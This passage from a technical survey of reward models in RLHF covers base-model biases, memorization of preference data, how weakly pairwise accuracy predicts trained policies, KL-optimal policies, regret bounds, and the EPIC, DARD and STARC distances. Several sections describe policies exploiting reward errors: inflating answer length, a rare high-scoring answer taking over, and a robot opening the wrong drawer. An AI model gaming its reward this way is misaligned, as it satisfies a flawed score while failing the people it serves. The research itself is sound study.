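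The training method may affect how long the bias lasts. Two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a term to the loss to preserve each base model's ability to generate text, and that term may have preserved its biases too. In their own experiments, Christian and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters. Full fine-tuning might remove more of the bias, or remove it with less data.

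These runs also cover only models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the comparison over the course of training uses a single prompt. Christian and colleagues fixed the random seeds, so we can't compare the gap between Llama and Gemma with the gap between two reward models that share a base model but differ in seed.

The use of one-word answers is a further limitation, since policies mostly write much longer answers. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but it did not formally test whether the differences between base models carry over to longer answers. A reward model could score "freedom" above "love" as a one-word answer and still score essays on the greatest thing ever by their clarity.

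### What reward models memorize from preference data

Preference data can add differences of their own. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured how much a reward model's judgment of a pair depends on having seen that pair in training. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is

CM = (average probability of the correct choice when the pair is in the training data) − (average probability when it is held out).

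If reward models trained on a pair give the human choice an average probability of 0.9 and those trained without it give 0.4, CM is 0.5. Two reward models with the same base model would then probably disagree on this pair if only one of them had trained on it. If both averages are 0.9, CM is zero, because the models can judge the pair from what they learned elsewhere.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B, using 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Each pair of answers appeared in 20 of its dataset's 25 subsets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with answers from 21 language models. Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs, with all answers from one language model. Final accuracy was 63% for PRISM and 69% for Community Alignment.

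Most pairs had low CM. To explain the rest, the researchers predicted each pair's values from features of the answers and the users, and found three patterns.

- **Easy pairs.** When users strongly preferred one answer, reward models became much more confident about the pair after training on it, but hardly more confident about similar pairs they hadn't seen. The models could reduce their loss this way without learning to judge new answers. On PRISM, the loss itself included the strength of the user's preference, which might explain part of this. But the pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss did not include it.
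- **Shortcuts specific to a dataset.** On PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. The reward models learned to favor the style of popular language models and memorized the exceptions. On Community Alignment, they memorized preferences from a group of users whom the dataset's creators had recruited in a separate wave.
- **Overgeneralized heuristics.** On unseen pairs, the reward models favored longer answers and answers that complied with the request. They had to memorize pairs in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal.

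Only some of this produces disagreement between reward models. If every model trained on a dataset learns to reward length, they all make the same errors as a result. They are more likely to disagree on examples where the shortcut fails, because each model gets those right only if it has memorized them. Shortcuts can also cause disagreement between models trained on different datasets. For example, a reward model can learn to favor one language model's style from PRISM, but not from Community Alignment, because a single language model wrote all its answers.

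Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three epochs, although accuracy on held-out data peaked after one, so ordinary reward models probably memorize less. The estimates for individual pairs are also noisy, because the researchers trained only five models without each pair. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The patterns are associations, and the researchers did not change the data or the models' activations to test whether the features cause the memorization.

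### Weighing the base model against the training

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested newer reward models, three of which allow a rough comparison of these sources. All three have 8 billion parameters. Two share Skywork's second-generation training process but have different base models. The third, from the Allen Institute for AI, shares a base model with one of those two but was trained differently.

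| Base model | Training | How often the reward model favors a user's wrong answer | Correlation between the confidence it favors and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Skywork | 31% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 | Skywork | 24% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | Allen Institute | 58% | 0.27 |

The second-to-last column covers only questions that the reward model answers correctly when the user makes no suggestion. For this bias, changing the training made a difference of 27 percentage points and changing the base model only 7. For confidence, the base model made the larger difference. Neither source is larger in general, and three models are too few to estimate either effect reliably. The training processes also differ in both data and method, so the table doesn't separate their effects.

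The preference data may matter most for properties that developers try to control. An older reward model that Fein and colleagues tested favored long answers to math problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to prevent this, penalized long answers and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Few developers would look for a bias toward communion or agency in their data, so such biases are more likely to survive from the base model.

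Some of these differences barely show up in standard benchmark scores. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared RewardBench scores with social biases across 24 models. Higher scores went with less stereotyping by race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not by gender (−0.37). The direction of gender bias varied among the five reward models they examined closely, even though three were based on Llama. So neither a similar benchmark score nor a shared base model family guarantees the same biases.

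### Policies trained against these reward models

Christian and colleagues suggest that the biases will affect policies trained with these reward models, but they infer this from the highest-scoring tokens and didn't train a policy in either of their two studies. In the 2025 study, they note that it is unclear how the reward models' behavior would interact with the policy's own pretraining and the KL penalty. Verhoeven and colleagues didn't train policies with reinforcement learning either. Nor did Fein and colleagues, although they used best-of-n sampling to test a correction for length bias.

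Other researchers have trained policies against some of the same reward models, or closely related ones, for different purposes. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately against Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model and its 27-billion-parameter Gemma-based one. The resulting policies scored 50.0 and 50.6 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, up from 23.7 before training, and 64.6 and 63.4 on a coding test. These benchmarks measure ability, so policies with similar scores could still favor different values. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) ranked policies on cultural alignment, which is closer to values. It trained them with several reward models, including Skywork's Gemma-based one, but did not isolate the effect of the base model.

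*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) estimated how Qwen- and Llama-based policies balance being informative with being kind when they comment on someone's work, but it used only one reward model, the Llama-based ArmoRM. After PPO training against ArmoRM, the balance the policies tried to project converged to a similar value for both base models and both preference datasets. With a method that uses no separate reward model, the Qwen-based policies put much more weight on being informative. A shared reward model may therefore make policies more alike in some respects. Whether Llama- and Gemma-based reward models would train the same policy toward different values remains untested.

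## How well does accuracy on preference pairs predict the optimized policy?

Pairwise accuracy predicts the optimized policy moderately well when reward models differ widely in accuracy, but poorly when their accuracies are similar. It predicts the results of best-of-n sampling better than those of reinforcement learning. Experiments showed this by training policies against many reward models and comparing the results with each model's accuracy.

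### Ten reward models that take turns as the gold model

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping the labels of a different share of the pairs for each model. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. A proxy's accuracy was the share of RewardBench answer pairs on which it favored the same answer as the gold model, so accuracy in this study is pairwise agreement between two reward models.

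They scored each optimized policy by its normalized drop ratio:

(G(proxy policy) − G(starting policy)) / (G(gold policy) − G(starting policy)).

G is a policy's average gold reward, and the two optimized policies differ only in which reward model they were optimized against. If optimizing against the gold model raises the gold reward by 2 points and optimizing against the proxy raises it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. A negative ratio means that optimizing against the proxy lowered the gold reward.

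The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-1,280 sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Policies still varied considerably when their reward models had similar accuracy. The ratio also depended on which of two models was the gold one. Agreement between them is the same in both directions, so agreement alone cannot predict this difference.

Flipping labels changes what a reward model learns, so these models differed in behavior and presumably also internally. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of an internal difference between models that behave alike. It also deliberately made the models unequal in quality, which makes a correlation easier to find. When Wen and colleagues instead trained reward models on growing portions of one dataset, the correlation for best-of-n was much lower than among reward models with different Qwen2.5 base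 models, possibly because the models trained on portions of the data were so similar in accuracy. Accuracy is even less help to a developer choosing among equally accurate reward models.

### Which test pairs improve the prediction?

Accuracy predicted the drop ratio slightly better when each prompt had more answers. With two answers per prompt, the correlation was 0.64 for both best-of-n and PPO. With five, it was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for PPO, and the best of several other ranking measures reached 0.68 and 0.69. For a fixed total number of answers, using more answers per prompt generally worked better than using more prompts. For a fixed number of human comparisons, using more answers per prompt helped with best-of-n but not noticeably with PPO.

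The quality of the answers in the test pairs also mattered. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-n when the preferred answer came from the middle of the gold model's ranking and the rejected one from lower down, and for PPO when the preferred answer came from the top and the rejected one from the middle. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy further toward high-scoring answers and so makes errors among good answers matter more.

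Sampling the test answers from the policy did not reliably improve the correlation. Compared with using RewardBench's original answers, it lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The PPO increase is too small to mean much, because the 0.61 fell to 0.48 when the researchers repeated the experiment to test KL penalties. That 0.48 was without a penalty. A penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation to 0.67, perhaps because it keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

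In one idealized case, accuracy would be all that a developer needs. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then the share of any increase in the proxy's score that is a real gain in gold reward equals

sin²(π · (accuracy − 1/2)).

Wen and colleagues computed this curve numerically, but the formula follows from the relation between correlation and pairwise agreement for jointly Gaussian scores. The share is 50% at 75% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. Their actual reward models included outliers far from the curve. As best-of-n sampling got stronger, the gold reward barely fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another, even where accuracies were similar.

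### Accuracy and the speed of training

Accuracy ignores the score gaps that drive reinforcement learning. Training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the policy's average, and the strength of the push grows with the difference. Razin and colleagues measure the available differences by the reward variance, the average over the policy's own answers of

(r(x, y) − average score for prompt x)².

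Suppose a policy gives two answers to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and −1, and another scores them 0.01 and −0.01. Both rank the pair correctly, but the reward variance is 1 under the first model and 0.0001 under the second, and the initial policy update is a hundredth as large under the second.

Low variance makes the gradient of the training objective nearly zero, so the policy improves slowly at first. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient also doesn't grow quickly once training begins, because the higher derivatives are close to zero too. The time needed for a given gain in reward is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

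Multiplying all scores by 100 would solve the problem in the two-answer example. But the variance has to come from answers the policy is likely to generate, so multiplying would not be enough for a reward model whose scores already vary widely, but mostly among answers the policy rarely generates.

An inaccurate reward model can therefore train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. For example, it could give one good answer a very high score and misrank nearly all other pairs. The policy would soon write mostly that answer, provided it sometimes wrote it before training.

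To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a policy based on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They varied the share of training prompts whose preference pairs came from the policy, and took the other pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward model kept the gold model's ranking but compressed its score gaps. The researchers put all scores on a common scale before measuring variance.

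| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies worked better than training on the gold reward directly. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

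These correlations come from only six reward models, and the negative one depends heavily on the sixth, the artificially compressed gold model. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers fall together from row to row, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. The compressed gold model's results can, and they support the theory. But its greater accuracy would matter more in longer training, where inaccurate reward models can lead to overoptimization.

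Best-of-n sampling uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may help explain why accuracy predicts best-of-n results better.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. Suppose two answers, A and B, are both excellent, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and the other only to B. For a policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B, the second model's scores are practically constant, so training stalls. If the policy sometimes writes B but almost never A, training stalls with the first model instead. Razin and colleagues found a similar dependence on the policy with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised the gold reward most varied among policies based on Pythia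 and Llama. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. The reward it assigned rose most during training, but because it was inaccurate, the gold reward did not rise correspondingly.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this with a harder benchmark, on which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They had 113 reward models select the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests. Scores on the harder benchmark predicted the results well, with a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

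Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Nearly all the reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced equally good policies, at about the level of a model trained directly on preference pairs (60.3). The benchmark roughly predicted policy performance only below that range. However, they report the best checkpoint across several training settings, which could hide reward models that led to overoptimization later in training. Averaging over ability tests could also hide differences in style or values.

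The policies were significantly worse when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. In the first case, even reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 share the same pretrained model, so later training alone was enough to create a mismatch. A reward model may work better when its representations resemble the policy's, but the researchers did not compare the representations. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model.

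### Equal accuracy, opposite outcomes

A broader test produced weaker correlations. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families against 13 reward models each. They measured each reward model's accuracy on the training prompts, using the same gold model that scored the policies. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

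Accuracy is a weak predictor partly because some errors help training. Suppose the best answer has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the policy initially writes the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training makes the mediocre answer dominant and then stalls. A less accurate reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 leads the policy directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues therefore tried an accuracy measure that ignores a ranking error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since training won't normally make such answers more likely. This usually improved the prediction, but the correlation remained below 0.4.

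*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two generative reward models with nearly equal accuracy. Such models write an explanation before choosing between two answers. On three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%, and RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. A Qwen3-8B policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving. With RRM-32B as the judge, the policy's reward also rose steadily, but its performance on other tests collapsed.

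The explanations differed much more than the choices. On the first benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a reason that didn't match a reference explanation, such as praising a response's bullet points when its real advantage was empathy. The figure for Qwen3-14B was 40%. Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated with policy performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of choices that were correct and had a matching reason correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96.

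The improvement is striking, but the comparison covers few reward models, and Lai and colleagues had trained some of them to give matching reasons. The same language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. A written explanation also may not reflect the computation behind a choice. The result supports examining more than a reward model's choices, but it doesn't establish what internal representations would add.

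*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to better chat performance, and that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to get higher reward scores by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

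### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Researchers can also compare the distributions of two reward models' scores instead of their rankings. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences on the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model, and optimized a policy against it. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and most of their proxies had 70 million.

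They rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This statistic uses a function k that is 1 for equal scores and approaches 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k within the proxy's scores + average k within the gold scores − 2 × average k between the two sets.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the proxy's and the gold model's score distributions is close to zero if the two distributions match. The gap between the models' average scores narrowed over the rounds, especially when each new reward model trained on all preferences collected so far. But within every round, the MMD eventually rose again as the policy moved far from its starting point, and it rose fastest in the first round. Wolf and colleagues argue that comparing average scores misses such differences between the distributions, particularly among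 high-scoring answers.

The method ignores which answer received which score, which is a serious weakness for comparing reward models. If a reward model's scores are symmetric around their mean, reversing the sign of every score leaves the distribution unchanged. The MMD between the original and reversed models would be zero, although they disagree on every pair. The MMD can also reflect harmless differences, because rescaling doesn't remove each prompt's arbitrary constant. The measure is therefore best used alongside pairwise agreement.

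### Failures that an average conceals

A high ranking score can also hide poor performance on one type of failure. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot's policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images. Robometer's pairwise accuracy, the share of success-failure pairs in which it scored the success higher, was 85% overall but only 54% when the failure was opening the wrong drawer.

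The overall figure looked good because wrong-drawer failures were rare. They made up about 17% of the starting policy's failures, so

0.85 ≈ 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91,

where 0.91 is the implied accuracy on all other failures. A second reward model with 95% accuracy on wrong-drawer failures and 83% on the others would have the same overall accuracy, but would be far less likely to confuse the two drawers.

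Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers instead rewarded actual completion of the task, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by a statistically insignificant 1.6. A developer who checked only Robometer's overall accuracy and the policy's success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

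Mild optimization makes a type of outcome more common if its average score exceeds the average of the outcomes it can replace. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Wrong-drawer failures therefore became more common along with successes, despite scoring slightly lower, and both replaced attempts that achieved little.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that requires only the starting policy's attempts. The test was correct in all nine of their main training studies, including seven where they made the prediction before training. The share of attempts that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in one block-stacking setup that the test flagged, and fell to zero in two setups that it didn't flag. In a further set of drawer experiments, a failure's growth correlated at 0.80 with its average score relative to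 all attempts, but at only 0.10 with the pairwise accuracy of ranking successes above it.

The evidence covers two robot tasks, and the test works only for failures someone has already identified. The same reasoning should apply to language models. For example, list-form answers became common in Eisenstein and colleagues' optimized policies, so developers could check whether a reward model gives such answers above-average scores before training a policy with it.

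### Similar policies can come from different reward models

Low pairwise accuracy is a good reason to reject a reward model. High agreement between two reward models on many of the policy's own answers makes it likely that they will select similar answers in mild best-of-n sampling. Neither figure measures score gaps, shows which bad answers score well, or covers answers missing from the test. Training a policy against each reward model and comparing the results seems more direct, but similar policies don't establish that the reward models are similar.

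Only the scores of the answers a policy writes affect its training. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that two reward functions produce nearly the same policy for a limited time if they differ only on answers that are rare at the start. With answer vectors of length 1, those answers must start out about 22,000 times rarer for the guarantee to last one more unit of training time. Two reward functions that produce similar policies early in training can therefore produce different ones later.

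Two policies can also end up alike because neither changed much. If two reward models each give nearly equal scores to all likely answers, a policy trained briefly against either one will stay close to where it began, even if the models rank those answers in opposite orders. A strong KL penalty has the same effect. The similar results that Malik and colleagues obtained with decent reward models are therefore weak evidence that those models computed similar rewards. Training from several starting policies, for longer and with a weaker penalty, would be a stricter test.

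## Which differences between reward functions lead to different policies?

With a fixed KL penalty, any difference between two reward functions changes the optimal policy, unless it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The size of the change depends on how large the score differences are relative to the penalty. The change may be negligible, or it may replace nearly everything the policy writes. A large enough difference changes the policy even if it occurs only on answers that the starting policy almost never produces.

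### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting policy's probability of answer y, r(y) the answer's score, and λ the penalty coefficient (earlier written β). The usual reinforcement learning objective is then to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

The solution is

π_r(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ),

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the score, which gives r(y) = λ log [π_r(y)/π₀(y)] + λ log Z. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

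λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the unique optimum.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) builds a training method, DPO, on this formula. It also shows that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a constant for each prompt, because Z cancels the constant. Solving the formula for the score gives the converse. If two reward functions share an optimal policy at the same λ, they can differ only in the term λ log Z, which is constant for each prompt.

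Doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving λ, so two reward models that rank all answers identically can still produce different policies at the same λ. When Shang and colleagues compared reward models, they controlled for scale by rescaling the rewards in each training batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

### A rare answer that takes over the policy

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, two common and one rare. Reward models r and s give the same scores to the common answers but different scores to the rare one.

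| | Worse common answer | Better common answer | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| Score from r | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Score from s | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Optimal policy for r, λ = 1 | 26.8% | 73.0% | 0.2% |
| Optimal policy for s, λ = 1 | 14.9% | 40.5% | 44.6% |
| Optimal policy for r, λ = 0.5 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 0.03% |
| Optimal policy for s, λ = 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 98.1% |

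If we draw pairs of answers from the starting policy, 98% of the pairs don't include the rare answer, and r and s agree exactly on those pairs. If we exclude pairs of identical answers, r and s still agree on 96% of the rest. Yet at λ = 0.5, one policy almost always writes the rare answer and the other almost never does.

Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. With s, it returns the rare answer whenever the samples include it, which happens 15% of the time for n = 16 and 92% for n = 256.

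So few pairs matter so much because of the exponential. An answer with starting probability p becomes roughly as likely as the common answers once its score exceeds theirs by about λ log(1/p). That gap is 4.6 points for p = 0.01 and λ = 1, but only about 1 point for p = one in a billion and λ = 0.05. In a real language model nearly every long answer is rare, so the useful comparison is between kinds of answers, such as padded ones or lists, with p as the probability of the whole kind.

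### Predicting the effect from samples

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive a formula for what happens to one reward when a policy is optimal for another. If the policy is optimal for s, the average of r changes by

Cov(r, e^(s/λ) / Z),

where Z is now the normalizing sum for s and the covariance is over answers from the starting policy. The formula holds because the optimal policy reweights each answer by e^(s/λ)/Z, and these weights average 1. The gain in r is therefore the weighted average of r minus its ordinary average, which is the definition of a covariance.

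In the example with λ = 1, optimizing r raises the average of r by 0.24, while optimizing s lowers it by 0.53. Optimizing r, however, raises the average of s by 0.19, compared with 2.09 from optimizing s directly.

This matters in practice because the formula requires no trained policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate it by sampling answers from the starting policy, scoring them with both reward models, and computing

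(average of r · e^(s/λ)) / (average of e^(s/λ)) − average of r.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the estimator on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model and on safety with a 7-billion-parameter model. It usually converged within 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly for small λ. But these tests used the same reward for optimization and measurement. The researchers suggest using the two-reward version to choose among reward models without training, but they did not test this.

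An estimate that looks stable can also be wrong if the samples miss a rare, high-scoring answer. With 100 samples from the three-answer example, there is a 37% chance that the rare answer never appears. The estimator would then predict that optimizing s raises r by about 0.23, when it actually lowers r by 0.53. A thousand samples would almost certainly include this answer but could easily miss a rarer one. If the rare answer had a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a score of 10, 1,000 samples would miss it 90% of the time, even though it would make up 54% of the optimal policy for s.

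### Why small errors can cause large regret

Regret is the true reward lost by optimizing the wrong reward function. Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound the difference that choosing r or s can make to any third reward g, such as the gold reward:

|average g under π_r − average g under π_s| ≤ C · SD(g) · √(average of (r − s)²).

Both the standard deviation and the average on the right are over answers from the starting policy. If B is the largest absolute score either model gives, the constant C is at most e^(2B/λ)/λ.

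For a fixed λ and bounded scores, the bound guarantees that the two policies become equally good as the score differences shrink to zero. For differences of ordinary size, it is too loose to tell us much. If g is r itself, the actual gap in the three-answer example at λ = 1 is 0.77, but the bound is about 6,900, even though r only ranges from −1 to 1. The proof also works if e^(2B/λ) in C is replaced with 1 divided by the smallest starting probability. This lowers the bound to 31, but it would not help for long answers, because their probabilities are tiny.

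The square root in the formula also depends on constant offsets between r and s, which don't affect the policy. A step in the proof uses the standard deviation of r − s instead, which is better for comparing reward models because it doesn't depend on each prompt's arbitrary zero point.

The bound is loose because tiny errors really can lead to large regret. Suppose two equally common answers have true scores of 0 and 1, and a bad answer has a starting probability of one in a million and a true score of −1. A reward model that scores the common answers correctly but gives the bad one 2.6 misranks about two pairs in a million and has a mean squared error of about 0.00001. At λ = 0.1, the optimal policy for this reward model produces the bad answer 95% of the time.

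Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that low training error does not guarantee low regret, a problem they call error-regret mismatch. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also consider a test set insufficient for evaluating a reward function, because optimizing the policy changes the distribution. This shift is one reason to expect the modest correlations that researchers have measured between reward model accuracy and policy quality.

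The penalty offers some protection if scores have a limited range. An answer's share of the optimal policy can't exceed its starting probability times e^(range/λ). With a range of 5 points and λ = 1, a one-in-a-million answer can reach at most 0.015%. With λ = 0.1, the factor is e^50, which is too large to limit that answer's share.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the Bradley-Terry loss, which they argue captures which answer is better but not by how much. Their claim is too strong because exact preference probabilities would determine every score gap, though real preference data rarely provide them.

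### Ensembles that share a bias

The same bound yields a theorem on ensembles. Suppose each training run produces a reward model drawn independently from some distribution, and r̄ is the average score over all possible runs. The difference in average gold reward between optimizing the mean score of n such models and optimizing r̄ then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

If r̄ equals the gold reward, a large ensemble is as good as the gold reward. Otherwise the ensemble converges on the optimal policy for r̄, including its errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the shared preferences that Eisenstein and colleagues found. They prove only the unbiased case, but the same steps work with r̄ in place of the gold reward. The exponential constant appears here too, so the theorem doesn't establish that five or ten models are enough.

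Averaging scores is more cautious than averaging policies. If half of all runs produced r and half produced s, the rare answer's average score would be 2, and at λ = 1 the optimal policy for the averaged scores would give that answer 4% of the time. Mixing the two separately optimized policies would give it 22% of the time.

### EPIC, DARD and STARC

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed distances between reward functions that are meant to predict regret without training a policy. Most of this work concerns agents that act over many steps, such as robots. The agent receives reward R(z, a, z′) for taking action a in state z and arriving in state z′, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

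Potential shaping changes such a reward by adding γΦ(z′) − Φ(z), where Φ is some function of the state. For example, it can add a bonus for moving toward a goal and a matching penalty for moving away. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, so shaping doesn't change which policies are better.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance, which ignores shaping and scale. The calculation has three steps:

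1. Replace each reward by R(z, a, z′) + E[γR(z′, A, Z′) − R(z, A, Z′) − γR(Z, A, Z′)], where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. This cancels any shaping.
2. Draw transitions from a chosen coverage distribution and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards.
3. Take √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

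Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret from following the optimal policy for the wrong reward is at most

16K · ‖R‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. The constant K must be large enough that no transition is more than K times as frequent under either optimal policy as in the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy relies on transitions that the sample barely contains, K is huge.

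The Mirage reward shows how EPIC distance can mislead when the transitions used to compute it have poor coverage. Mirage matches the true reward of a maze task everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. On transitions from a randomly moving agent, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward model trained on preferences. But the policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, while the one trained on the preference model had −5.6, nearly as good as training on the true reward (−5.2). Adding transitions from an expert, who gets around the wall that hides the spot, raised Mirage's distance to 0.397. Coverage therefore affects whether a lower EPIC distance to the true reward is a sign of a better reward model, which is how the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it.

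Broad coverage can make EPIC's distances misleading, because its first step evaluates rewards on transitions between arbitrary states, including impossible ones such as a household robot teleporting across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards are unreliable on such transitions. Their distance, DARD, instead draws next states from a model of the environment. In a navigation task, one learned reward had an EPIC distance of 0.69 from the true reward but a DARD distance of 0.03. The policy trained on that learned reward did as well as one trained on a shaped version of the true reward, so DARD's distance was more accurate. DARD can be sensitive to noise when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, and Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a bound on regret.

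STARC, the family of distances that Skalse and colleagues propose, also ignores any redistribution of reward among the possible outcomes of an action that leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. One version replaces each reward by

E[R(z, a, Z′) − V(z) + γV(Z′)],

where V(z) is the expected future reward from state z under some fixed policy. It then divides by the overall size of the result and measures the distance between the two rescaled rewards. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way.

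| Distance | Differences it ignores | What it requires | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scale, shaping | Rewards for arbitrary transitions | Upper bound, given coverage |
| DARD | Scale, shaping | A model of the environment | None proved |
| STARC | Scale, shaping, redistribution among outcomes | Sampled transitions, usually a value function V | Upper and lower bounds |

In small random environments, with about 49,000 pairs of reward functions, the correlation with actual regret was 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for this version of STARC.

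### The dispute over EPIC's guarantee

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's bound should measure regret relative to the difference in reward between the best and worst policies. Losing one point is serious if that difference is only two points, but the bound scales with ‖R‖, which can be far larger.

Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, one with a reward of 100 and the other with −100. These rewards average to zero, so they don't affect any policy's expected return. EPIC doesn't remove them, so if two reward functions share them, their correlation can be close to 1 even when the functions disagree about everything a policy can influence. Skalse and colleagues prove that, as a result, no constant multiple of the EPIC distance bounds regret as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. STARC distances do provide such a bound.

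The STARC paper also proves that EPIC can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank policies identically in every environment, so a large distance need not mean high regret. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and that no lower bound can hold across all environments because actions have no effect in some of them. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment in advance. Both papers' theorems are correct, and the disagreement is about which kind of regret matters.

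### Which tools work for language models?

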